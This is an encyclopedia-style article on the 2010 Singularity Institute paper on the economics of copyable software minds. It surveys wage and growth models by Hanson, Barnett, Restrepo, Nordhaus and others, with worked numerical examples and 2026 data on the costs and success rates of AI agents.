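# "Economic Implications of Software Minds": the Singularity Institute's 2010 analysis of copyable digital workers

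## The 2010 paper, its authors and its assumptions

"Economic Implications of Software Minds" is a 2010 paper by Steven Kaas, Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon and Peter Salamon on the economic effects of copyable minds that run as computer programs. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, published the paper in San Francisco. In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

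A software mind here means a program that can do a person's intellectual work. Engineers might design one from scratch, or they might scan a particular human brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. The second kind is called an emulation (older writing often calls it an upload, and the economist Robin Hanson shortens the word to "em"). In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) explored a future in which emulations arrive early because designing intelligence from scratch proves too hard. The route makes little difference to much of the economics, because both produce a file that can do a person's work and is easy to copy.

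Economists usually treat the supply of workers as changing slowly, over generations, while machines and buildings accumulate as fast as people choose to invest in them. Copyable workers would remove this difference, because a firm short of engineers could make more of them much as it now buys more computers.

### Publication record

Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) lists the paper as a Singularity Institute manuscript dated 10 August 2010. MIRI's own publication list places it in the proceedings of ECAP 2010, published by Verlag Dr. Hut. The two entries can both be correct, since the manuscript is dated eight weeks before the conference. However, Sotala cites other institute papers from the same conference as parts of the proceedings volume and this one only as a manuscript, perhaps because the manuscript was the fuller version or the one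 readers could find online.

ECAP is the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy. According to Technische Universität München's *E-CAP10* notice, the conference is the European affiliate of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy, and the 2010 meeting was scheduled for 4 to 6 October at the university's Garching campus. The general theme of the proceedings volume, *ECAP10* (2010), was the foundations and limits of interaction between people and machines. One session was on the "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence starts to transform the world faster than people can follow.

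The institute had its own reasons to want papers at the conference. In *Singularity Call for Papers*, Carl Shulman passed the conference's invitation on to readers of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, and argued that good submissions could help legitimate the field, while poor ones might do the opposite. Shulman added that the institute might pay for some authors' travel and named Anna Salamon as the person to ask. MIRI lists five papers from the proceedings. The paper by Kaas and colleagues is the one on economics, and the others cover topics such as whether a superintelligent machine would be benevolent and whether a compact theory of intelligence is possible.

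"Economic Implications of Software Minds" began as "Software Minds and Endogenous Growth", one of the projects in the institute's 2010 Singularity Research Challenge, a fundraising drive that let donors earmark money for particular papers. Donors earmarked money for only two papers, and this was not one of them. The authors still wrote a conference paper and continued to develop it afterwards, though MIRI's list includes no later journal version.

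### The authors and the visiting-fellows program

Two of the four authors, Anna Salamon and Rayhawk, worked at the institute. According to notes of a February 2011 conversation from Open Philanthropy (2011), a grant-making organisation, Salamon was working with Shulman to get the group's ideas into academic publications, and Rayhawk was writing a position paper for a conference on artificial general intelligence. Salamon and Rayhawk had already contributed to a paper on AI forecasting methods for the 2009 ECAP meeting.

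Kaas had a looser connection, or at least a less documented one. MIRI lists Kaas as co-author of a second 2010 work, on reducing long-term catastrophic risks from AI, with Salamon, Rayhawk, Shulman and others. In an interview on xuenay, Kaj Sotala's blog, a participant in the institute's work named Mike recalls having "kibitzed on a paper" with Kaas over a summer, but it is uncertain whether it was this paper. MIRI lists Peter Salamon only on the economics paper and gives no affiliation for him.

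Much of the institute's writing in these years drew on volunteers recruited through a visiting-fellows program. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (December 2009), Anna Salamon wrote that the program began with fifteen LessWrong readers, who spent the summer of 2009 in a large house in Santa Clara, California, working on projects meant to reduce existential risk. (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation at the time.) The call replaced that single summer with rolling admission. The institute covered room and board, and airfare for those who needed it, but paid no stipend. Fellows could write papers "to seed academic literatures" on AI risk, and Salamon named the economics of AI software engineering as one possible subject.

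*Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, the call for summer 2010, invited people to come for as little as a week. A software developer who had joined the 2009 group reported spending five weeks there on several projects at once, including papers. The institute hoped that fellows would carry its academic papers forward, but the work went more slowly than planned. A short conference paper with four authors and no dedicated funding fits that setting well enough.

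### Raising a worker and copying one

Human workers take far longer to produce than copies of software workers. Sotala notes that a child takes nine months to gestate and then close to two or even three decades to become productive, depending on the type of work. He also cites a US estimate that raising a child costs between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, or roughly $12,000 to $14,000 a year. Parents and schools pay these costs again for every person, and an experienced surgeon can't copy their skills to a newborn.

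A software mind may also be slow and expensive to produce the first time. Its developers have to write the program or scan the brain, and the mind may then need years of training in a profession. But they pay for this only once. Suppose creating a software mind and training it as an engineer costs $10 million. A single copy would have to earn back the whole sum, while 10,000 copies would have to earn back $1,000 each, and every copy starts work with the full training of the original. After that, the only expense is the running cost, which is the yearly cost of keeping one software mind working, including hardware, energy and upkeep.

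Because software minds can be copied, their supply can respond to demand much faster than the supply of human workers. If the price of a software mind's work rises above its running cost, someone with spare hardware can start another copy the same day. By contrast, higher wages for nurses lead more students to choose nursing, but the shortage eases only some years later.

### The production function

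To work out what follows, economists need a rule that connects workers and machines with output. They call such a rule a production function, and a common textbook version, the Cobb–Douglas function, is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is the economy's total output in a year. K is capital, the machines, buildings and equipment built up through investment. L is labour, the amount of work done. A is the level of technology, so a higher A means more output from the same machines and workers. The exponent α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly output responds to capital, and 1−α does the same for labour. Economists often set α at about one third.

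Because the two exponents add up to 1, doubling both capital and labour doubles output, while doubling only one of them raises it by less. If α is one third, doubling the number of workers without adding machines raises output by about 59%, because each worker then has half as much equipment.

The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more worker. For this function it equals (1−α)Y/L, a fixed fraction of output per worker. In a competitive market it also equals the wage, because an employer will not pay more than a worker adds and rival employers would bid up a lower wage. In the example just given, doubling the workforce with capital fixed lowers the marginal product, and so the wage, by about 21%. Doubling capital with the workforce fixed raises it by about 26%.

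That last figure illustrates what economists call a complement. A machine is a complement to workers if it makes their work more valuable, as a crane does for a builder, and a substitute if it replaces them. In the Cobb–Douglas function, ordinary capital complements labour as a whole, even if individual machines take over many jobs.

Software minds are physically a kind of capital, because people build them and run them on hardware that they buy, but they do what workers do, so the simplest treatment counts them as labour. If H is the number of human workers and S the number of software minds, each able to do one person's work, then L = H + S. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and economic growth, also includes both human and digital workers in L (it attaches α to labour instead of capital, which makes no substantive difference). If each software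 mind does the work of b people, perhaps because it runs faster than a brain, the sum becomes L = H + bS. Sotala estimates that a mind running only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of work every year.

### What the paper assumes, and what the argument needs

This account relies on published descriptions of the paper because the full text was not available. They establish a few of its assumptions. The minds are digital and copyable, and Sotala, who groups the paper with work by Hanson on machine intelligence, describes its scope as digital minds in general, not only emulations. The project's earlier title shows that the authors also had endogenous growth in mind. *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011), a classification of mathematical models of the singularity, describes endogenous growth models as ones in which technology improves as a result of activity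 within the economy. In the formula, this means that research and production raise A, rather than A simply rising at a rate set from outside.

The published descriptions do not record the authors' position on running costs, ownership or competition. Any argument from copying to wages and growth still needs assumptions about all three, and about what a software mind can do.

The equation L = H + S holds only if a software mind can take over a whole job. A program that handles nine tenths of an accountant's tasks and leaves the rest to a person is partly a complement, because it makes the remaining human tenth more valuable. The size of that remainder, and whether it shrinks, matters much more than how well the program performs its own tasks. A software mind can replace a programmer, but it would need a robot to do physical work such as plumbing.

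The next condition is cost. Sotala treats copying as free apart from access to the hardware, which seems right for any ordinary program, so the cost depends almost entirely on running the copies. Estimates of the computing power required varied widely at the time. For emulations, Sotala cites a 2008 study in which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that the most likely requirement was between 10^18 and 10^25 calculations per second, and that such machines would cost $1 million at some date between 2019 and 2044. For minds designed from scratch, Sotala also cites estimates as low as 10^11. A $1 million computer that lasts five years costs $200,000 a year before electricity, and few employers would choose it over a person on an average salary. Most would choose it if the price fell to $10,000, or $2,000 a year.

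The amount of hardware available at the start matters too. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) summarises a talk that Sandberg and Shulman gave at the same Munich conference. They argued that if computing power is the main obstacle, the first human-level program will need about as much hardware as its makers can afford, leaving little for copies. If software is the main obstacle, hardware will have kept getting cheaper in the meantime, and the makers can run many copies as soon as the program works. An economic model in which S grows smoothly from zero is closer to the hardware case.

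Ownership affects how income is divided more than it affects the total. A company that owns a designed program collects whatever the program earns. Sotala raises the possibility that an emulation might legally count as the same person as the human whose brain was the model. It could then hold property and keep its own wages. Courts or lawmakers would also have to decide whether each further copy is a new person with an equal claim. The formula does not distinguish between these cases, but the choice of legal regime could make a very large difference to a human household that lives on wages and owns no shares in hardware or software.

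The argument depends on competition more than it may appear to. Cheap copying makes the work cheap only if several suppliers undercut one another, or if a single supplier cannot stop others from copying its program. A firm that had the only good software lawyer and could prevent others from copying it would earn more by running fewer copies and charging nearly what human lawyers charge. Human lawyers' wages would then fall far less than the program's running cost suggests, and the firm would keep the difference between its price and that cost as profit.

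## How copying sets wages and the number of minds

No published description of the paper by Kaas and colleagues gives its conclusions on wages or population, or a formula for either. The usual argument about both predates the paper and appears in Hanson's 1994 essay on uploads. It starts with the choice of whether to run one more copy.

### The copying condition

A software mind costs c a year to run, and its kind of work pays a yearly wage of w. As long as w is higher than c, anyone who can start another copy gains w − c a year by doing so. But each copy adds to the supply of labour, which lowers the marginal product of labour and with it the wage. Copying stops being worthwhile once w falls to c. If w fell further, owners would switch some copies off.

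The running cost therefore sets the wage, and the number of minds is whatever brings the marginal product down to that level. In the Cobb–Douglas function, setting the marginal product equal to c and solving for labour gives

L = K [(1−α)A / c]^(1/α)

The number of software minds is this total minus the number of human workers, or S = L − H. Human workers who do the same jobs also earn c, because no employer would pay a person more than an equally good copy costs.

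In an ordinary economy, new machines and better technology raise wages, because the number of workers hardly changes in response. In the formula above, more capital (K) or better technology (A) increases the number of minds (L), and the wage stays at the cost of running one (c). The wage changes only when that cost does, which is why Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* finds that wages can eventually fall as fast as computer prices.

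In Hanson's 1994 version, emulations have a say in whether anyone copies them. He gives the example of an emulated contract lawyer who is neutral about having more people like herself around. She would agree to a copy if she expected its wages to give it a life worth living. She might agree even if the copy had to start in debt for its own hardware, provided it could earn enough to repay the loan. Many emulations would refuse such terms, but a few who kept accepting would be enough to drive wages down. They would go on copying themselves until lawyers' pay fell to about the lowest amount that any one of them would work for. Many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs even though there were more lawyers overall, and a large share of those lawyers would be copies of one person.

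An emulation's wage floor is its running cost plus whatever else the least demanding capable candidate insists on. Hanson expected this extra amount to shrink. Lenders would look for capable people who were content with little, since they would be the most likely to repay, and each round of copying would make such people a larger share of the population. He did not expect emulations to become as poor as possible, because a lineage that spent money on new skills and useful rest would earn more in the long run than one that copied itself recklessly. He expected only unproductive spending to disappear.

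Human incomes have grown faster than populations for the past few centuries. Emulations could multiply as fast as factories built the hardware and lenders financed it, so their population could grow faster than their wealth.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an economy has one million human workers, a wage of $100,000 a year, α = 1/3 and a fixed stock of other capital, such as buildings and machinery. Software minds that can do any job then become available at a running cost of $20,000 a year. The wage is proportional to L^(−1/3), so labour has to grow by a factor of 5³, or 125, for the wage to fall to $20,000. Gross output is proportional to L^(2/3) and grows by a factor of 25.

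| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 1 million | 1 million |
| Software minds | 0 | 124 million |
| Wage | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Gross output | $150 billion | $3,750 billion |
| Total human wages | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Income of capital owners | $50 billion | $1,250 billion |
| Running costs of software minds | 0 | $2,480 billion |

About two thirds of the new output pays for the copies' hardware, energy and upkeep. People receive the remaining $1,270 billion, about 8.5 times what they had before. Nearly all of it goes to the owners of the buildings and machinery, which have become far more valuable because there are so many more workers to use them. Owning a software mind brings no profit in this example because each copy earns only what it costs to run.

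A person who lives on wages alone loses 80% of their income, while a person with the same job and an average share of the capital goes from $150,000 a year to $1.27 million. Only a fifteenth of an average share, which paid about $3,300 a year before the minds arrived, is enough to make up for the lost wages. Hanson therefore suggested that people spread their savings widely and look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other assets. If governments had to act, he preferred taxing emulations and their copies to banning them, though he noted that such a tax would transfer money from the relatively poor to the relatively rich if each copy counted as a person.

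The multiples depend heavily on α. If it were one half, a fivefold fall in the wage would require only 25 times as much labour, and output would grow only fivefold. In the example, capital would not stay fixed for long, because its return has risen 25-fold and people would build more of it. Under the copying condition, the added capital would lead to more minds at the same wage of $20,000. The example also assumes that hardware makers can supply 124 million copies without raising their prices. A shortage of chips would raise the running cost, and the wage would stop falling sooner.

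### Limits on copying and monopoly ownership

If a law in the example economy allowed only one software mind per human worker, labour would double and the wage would fall by 21%, to about $79,000. Each permitted copy would earn about $59,000 a year more than it cost to run. A government that auctioned the permits could collect about $59 billion a year, nearly three times what human workers lost in wages.

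Anyone who ran an illegal copy, or moved the work to a country without a limit, would gain the same $59,000. Hanson doubted that bans would hold without a world government or strong treaties, and he thought that delay had drawbacks too. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the eventual change would be more sudden, and the first few emulations would have a larger advantage over everyone who came later.

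A single owner of the technology also has a reason to limit copying. In a PhD exam question published on the economics website Econlib (2013), researchers patent a perfect substitute for human labour that costs nothing to copy. In the suggested answer, also on Econlib, the patent-holder limits the number of AIs to keep their price up. Wages fall, though not to zero, and output per human still rises.

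How much this protects workers depends on how quickly the wage drops as copies multiply. In the example economy, a monopolist would earn the most by running about 37.5 million copies. The wage would then settle near $29,600, which is better than $20,000 but still a loss of about 70%. If copies cost nothing to run, the monopolist would have no reason to stop adding them, because under the Cobb–Douglas function every extra copy would still increase revenue. The Econlib answer therefore holds only in an economy that absorbs extra labour less easily than this one. Even without a monopoly, Hanson expected some prices to stay well above running cost, because someone has to recover the expense of training the first copy.

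### Work that only humans can do

The copying condition holds for work that a software mind can take over completely. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *AGI Scenarios*, model other work by dividing jobs into tasks of different complexity, which machines take over starting with the simplest. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it. Wages may also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment in capital and makes labour too abundant relative to capital.

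Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks which kinds of work would stay with people even if machines could do everything. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in his model means enough computing power can replicate any valuable work. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing unless the amount of this work grows too or its price rises without limit. Energy production and logistics are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. Restrepo suggests hospitality and arts and crafts as examples.

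Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may remain exclusively human. Even human-only work does not bring rising wages, because a worker can earn at most p × CEU. CEU ("compute-equivalent units") is the computing power needed to replicate the work, and p is the extra output that one more unit of computing power would yield elsewhere. If a potter charged more, automating pottery would be profitable. This is the same copying condition, with the running cost measured by what the computers could otherwise produce.

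This ceiling stays fixed while the economy grows with its computing power, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and cites an estimate that it could reach 10^54 in the long run. Ten billion human brains would together perform 10^28 operations per second, based on the highest estimate he cites of 10^18 per brain.

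Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. He imagines a small group of workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing things the old way. They could earn their old wages there, so if the market already puts everyone to their most productive use, they must earn at least that much outside. Wages fall by 80% in the worked example because production there also requires fixed capital. In Restrepo's model, computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, so workers in the zone need nothing else. In the example, they would need buildings and machinery, and would have to outbid 124 million software minds for them. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails when other inputs are scarce, but adds that wages and the income from those inputs would still rise combined, as they do in the example.

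The proof covers only total wages, so individual workers can still lose. The wage for a skill drops suddenly if software is the last obstacle to automating it, because the skill stops being scarce as soon as the software works, but falls gradually if the last obstacle is computing power.

Some customers will pay extra for a human waiter or musician however good the machines are. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, expects this preference to slow the fall in labour's share of income but probably not to stop it. Many other goods will stay scarce too and compete for the same spending. People will also give up more by spending time on human-made goods as the alternatives improve.

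### Costs and success rates in 2026

Current AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are only partial substitutes for workers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's own researchers use them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the list prices outside customers pay. That was up from a little over $600 in mid-August (Fortune, 2026). Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds a similar pace of growth.

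At $2,400 a day, each researcher's agents cost $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Those agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour days per working day, so one agent working full time costs about $420 a day, or $105,000 a year. This estimate is rough because it divides a median by an average, and OpenAI's own cost is probably below its list prices. At $105,000 a year, an agent would be an expensive replacement for an average worker, even if it could do the whole job.

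The agents usually can't yet complete long tasks without human help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Success also varies by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. At a 46% success rate, each finished task costs a little over twice the price of one attempt, not counting the time people spend finding the failures.

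Researchers interviewed by OpenAI still criticised the agents' research judgement, so human judgement complements the agents' work. But there are also signs that agents may substitute for staff. In a survey of 101 people that The Rundown AI also reports, the median answer to a hypothetical question was that three months with the most advanced agents would be worth giving up 40% of the team's staff.

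### Buyers who prefer tools

Hanson's argument assumes that employers will want software minds once they are cheap, which Dourado doubts in *The behavioral economics of strong AI*. Most travel agents were replaced by websites that list flights, not by the artificial agents that people in the 1980s and 1990s imagined phoning to talk over their plans. Dourado argues that an emulation would bring back the inefficiencies of dealing with a person. Customers would have to be polite to it, and it would resent constant monitoring. Its employers might also come to feel responsible for its welfare, which would be a heavy burden with a trillion emulations on subsistence pay. If advanced tools without feelings are widely available, buyers may prefer those.

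This objection affects the number of minds living at subsistence much more than it affects the wage. Dourado accepts the basic economics and expects the value of labour to fall substantially. A website that does everything a travel agent did can lower the agent's wage to the cost of the website, with no mind involved. Dourado still expects large increases in income per head, even counting any artificial beings whose welfare matters morally.

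His reasons also apply mainly to emulations, since engineers might design a mind from scratch that did not care whether anyone monitored it. Among emulations, selection of the kind Hanson describes would favour those who tolerate monitoring and low pay. Specialised tools also leave work between tasks for someone to do. Dourado grants that, other things being equal, general intelligence is worth much more than specialised intelligence.

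### Wages below human subsistence

A person could live on the worked example's $20,000 wage in most countries, but under the copying condition the wage would fall to $2,000 if the running cost did. Barnett (2025) makes this argument at greater length in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI.

Barnett's short-run concern is that AGIs could multiply much faster than the capital they work with. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would be an enormous project. Barnett warns that this simple version of the argument can mislead, because AGIs would also build infrastructure and do research. If labour and capital grew in proportion and nothing else were scarce, wages would hold steady, and better technology would raise them.

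His long-run argument adds a fixed factor, an input such as land whose quantity investment cannot increase. With T for land, the production function becomes

Y = A K^α L^β T^γ, with α + β + γ = 1

If capital and labour both grow by a factor of m while land stays the same, the wage changes by a factor of m^(−γ). If γ is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves the wage. Only rising productivity, A, can offset this, and Barnett argues that A cannot rise forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

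Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people died, labour became scarcer and pay recovered. AGIs that can replace every worker would remove this limit, because the supply of labour would no longer depend on human survival. The new minimum wage would be the cost of the energy an AGI needs, which could be much lower than the cost of keeping a person alive. A large population of AGIs could also raise the prices of land and food.

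Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in some kind of work, meaning that they give up less by doing it than a machine would. Barnett agrees that this can guarantee people work, but it doesn't ensure that the pay will cover their food.

Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Wages could stay higher if technology improved quickly enough, if laws shielded workers from competition, or if customers wanted to hire humans. Distrust of AGIs in management and government would also preserve some jobs for a while. Under unrestricted copying, however, better technology leads to more minds and leaves wages at the cost of running one, so it can raise wages only while the number of AGIs lags behind.

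Restrepo is less worried about land and energy, because he expects AGI to help expand the supply of both. Barnett's forecast covers only wages. He is broadly optimistic about living standards, since people could live on dividends, government payments or charity, unless they lost their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

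## How copyable labour changes economic growth

In the worked example, the stock of buildings and machinery stayed fixed while the minds multiplied. Over a longer period, people would invest part of their new income, which could buy more workers as well as more machines. The 2010 paper's original title suggests that this was one of its main subjects, but no published description gives its conclusions on growth. Sandberg surveyed growth models the same year in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He concluded that either copyable minds or even slightly increasing returns (where doubling every input more than doubles output) would make extremely rapid growth likely.

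### Growth when investment can buy workers

An ordinary economy can't grow for long just by adding machines, because capital has diminishing returns. Suppose the workforce and technology do not change, α is one third, and people save a constant fraction of output, which at first adds 10% a year to the capital stock. By the time capital has grown eightfold, output has only doubled. Saving has also only doubled, so it now adds just 2.5% a year to the larger capital stock. Eventually all the saving goes into replacing worn-out equipment, and output per worker then rises only if technology improves.

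Software minds remove this limit because investment can increase both inputs. If M is the number of software minds, the production function becomes

Y = A K^α M^(1−α)

The formula ignores human workers, whose contribution becomes negligible once minds greatly outnumber them. Each mind needs hardware that costs p, so total wealth is W = K + pM. Investors get the most output by adding minds until a dollar of hardware yields as much as a dollar of ordinary capital. That happens when ordinary capital makes up a fraction α of wealth and the minds' hardware makes up the rest. Substituting K = αW and M = (1−α)W/p gives

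Y = A α^α ((1−α)/p)^(1−α) W

Once labour can be copied, output is proportional to wealth, so doubling wealth doubles output however rich the economy already is. Economists call this an AK model, after the formula Y = AK, where K is everything investment can buy. Restrepo similarly finds that output grows in line with computing power once machines do all the bottleneck work.

If people save a fraction s of output, wealth grows by sY a year. The growth rate before depreciation is therefore

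g = s A α^α ((1−α)/p)^(1−α)

With α = 1/3, halving the price of hardware multiplies g by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, so growth of 10% a year becomes 15.9%. If wear and obsolescence destroyed 8% of wealth a year, net growth would rise proportionally more, from 2% to 7.9%. The same halving lowers the wage by only about 21%, because investors now earn more on every dollar and a mind has to match that return to be worth running.

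When labour can be copied, a single improvement in technology raises the growth rate permanently, whereas in an ordinary economy it speeds up growth only until capital has caught up. Continuing progress therefore makes growth accelerate. If hardware prices kept halving every two years, g would rise by 59% every two years. Growth itself could also produce the improvements, as in endogenous growth models. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that growth in its AK-type economy is explosive if technology rises as any positive power of output.

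Research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* summarises a model of an automated economy that grows explosively if each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. Whether it does depends on labour's share of income today and on how quickly returns diminish in research on AI algorithms and computing hardware.

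A fixed factor such as land also restores diminishing returns. If land has an exponent of γ, output is proportional to W^(1−γ) and the growth rate of wealth is proportional to W^(−γ), so growth slows as wealth rises. The table starts from growth of 10% a year and holds technology and hardware prices constant. In its last column, the fixed factor is human labour, as in an economy without software minds.

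| Growth in wealth so far | No fixed factor | Land fixed (exponent 0.1) | Human labour fixed (exponent 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Tenfold | 10% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Thousandfold | 10% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| Millionfold | 10% | 2.5% | 0.001% |

With land fixed, a thousandfold expansion takes about 100 years instead of 69. A shortage of land would eventually slow the economy, but far later than a shortage of workers does now.

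### Hanson's growth model

Hanson (1998) announced a model of this kind in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, twelve years before the paper by Kaas and colleagues. Hanson's model covers both emulations and minds designed from scratch. In the full version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, labour consists of human workers plus machine intelligences, while ordinary computers and all other capital are two further inputs. The model assumes that investors can produce new machines instantly, that nothing wears out, and that human population, general technology and computer prices follow trends set outside the model.

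Unlike the AK model, Hanson's has diminishing returns even when every input grows together. He chose this to get a steady growth rate and to keep his estimates conservative. The exponents are 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for general capital and 0.02 for ordinary computers. Population grows by 1.5% a year and technology by 1%, while computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. Without machine intelligence, the growth rate is

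(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3%

The top line adds up the sources of growth, and the division accounts for the extra capital that growth makes possible. Once machines can do human work, labour's exponent moves to the computers, and human population growth drops out:

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45%

With copyable labour, the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Most of the extra growth comes from falling hardware prices. If the hardware for minds stayed at a constant price while other computers still got cheaper, growth would rise only to about 7%. If all computer prices halved every four years instead of every two, growth would rise to about 25%.

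In this model, human wages rise for a long time before they fall. While computers are expensive, they do only the jobs in which their advantage over people is greatest. This raises human wages because jobs complement one another. As computer prices drop, computers take over more jobs, until there are no jobs left in which people's advantage is much larger. Wages then fall nearly as fast as computer prices. In Hanson's example, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years. The example assumes that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th, that computer prices halve every two years, and that output per person grows by 22% a year.

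Wages could keep rising if people's advantage in the last jobs left to them had no upper limit, or if customers continued to value human service. In one variation of the model, work done only by humans keeps an exponent of 0.05. Wages then rise with output, and the economy doubles every 27 months.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience, choosing its parameters to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time to 13 months, and lowering it to 0.24 left no steady growth rate. A model this sensitive can show that acceleration is possible, but it can't usefully estimate its speed. Hanson based his main results on the version with outside trends.

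### Extrapolating from past growth eras

Hanson's separate estimate from economic history appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article he wrote in 2008. By his account, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Farming populations then doubled about every 900 years, roughly 250 times as fast. After the Industrial Revolution, world output came to double about every 15 years, another 60-fold increase. If a third transition brought a similar jump, he wrote, the economy would double in somewhere from a week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 actually gives about three weeks and three months.)

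This pattern is much weaker evidence than the model. It rests on two transitions, and the figures for the first are estimates of prehistoric population. It also doesn't include a mechanism, so it can't be used to work out how the result would change if hardware were expensive or humans kept some jobs. Hanson acknowledged that it would be foolish to confidently expect such patterns to continue, but he thought it would also be foolish to ignore them.

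To show that his model's growth rates were not absurd, Hanson cited his own 1998 projection. Its median prediction was that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. The projection has held up poorly so far. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, updated in July 2026, still shows US output growth around its historical average.

The 2008 article also makes an economic argument that does not depend on the historical pattern. Hanson thought that being able to make and retire workers as fast as needed could by itself double or quadruple growth rates, and that falling computer costs and faster innovation in computing would raise them further.

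### Bottlenecks

The fastest of these growth rates require minds that can do nearly every task. The effect of a few remaining human tasks depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, shows that if this elasticity is above one, computers and software take a growing share of production, and growth accelerates. If it is below one, their share shrinks, and even very rapid progress in computing eventually stops adding to growth.

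Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and computers that improve by 10% a year. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rise sharply, unlike in Hanson's model, because computers never become perfect substitutes for people. Labour's share of the economy shrinks, but the economy grows much faster than that share falls.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) assumes the less favourable case, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. In this model, spending on chips and research increases the computing power available for AI. Training larger systems widens the range of tasks AI can do, leaving the rest to people, and running more copies increases the amount of each automated task that gets done.

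Even with unlimited copies, automating 90% of tasks at an elasticity of 0.5 raises the economy's total labour input at most tenfold if displaced workers leave the workforce, or a hundredfold if they all move to the remaining tasks. Once AI can do every task, the limit disappears and the economy approaches AK-style growth, although users can add a fixed factor that slows it.

*GATE* lets users choose the assumptions, so it does not give a single forecast. It may be too conservative because AI in the model does not speed up research outside computing. On the other hand, its standard version assumes a planner who invests for everyone's benefit, whereas private companies would probably invest less in research because competitors share the gains.

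Growth models from 2026 differ on whether bottlenecks rule out explosive growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which explosive growth requires removing every "weak link" in production. The paper argues that the last weak link will be checking AI's work, which could hold back the economy even if AI did 99% of the execution. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation*, capital and labour may complement each other at any given level of automation, but new data and capital keep extending the range of automated tasks until human labour hardly matters to production.

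These results can be reconciled. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5 and displaced workers leaving, the limit is a tenfold gain at 90% automation, a hundredfold gain at 99% and a thousandfold gain at 99.9%. Each further tenfold gain requires automating nine tenths of the remaining work. Growth can therefore stay fast as long as the human share of the work keeps shrinking by a steady proportion, but it stalls if the last 1% proves much harder to automate than the rest.

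*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI research. More capable AI can take over more research tasks, but it doesn't increase the number of automated researchers. Increasing their number requires more effective computing power, which efficiency improvements can supply. Progress slows if either capability or efficiency lags too far behind the other.

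### Tests for accelerating growth

Nordhaus also proposed seven tests of whether the US economy was approaching a singularity, which he defined as growth above 20% a year. Five were negative in 2015. Consumers were not shifting their spending towards goods with rapidly falling prices, and productivity and wages were not accelerating. Capital goods were not getting cheaper at an increasing rate, and capital per unit of output was not rising rapidly.

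The two positive tests were a rising share of income going to capital and a rising share of computers, software and other information capital in the total capital stock. In his simulation, acceleration becomes obvious once capital receives about 80% of income. At the rate of increase since 2000, that would happen around 2100, and the test based on information capital gave a date more than a century away. These dates extrapolate trends that mostly predate modern AI, so they cannot account for a sudden acceleration.

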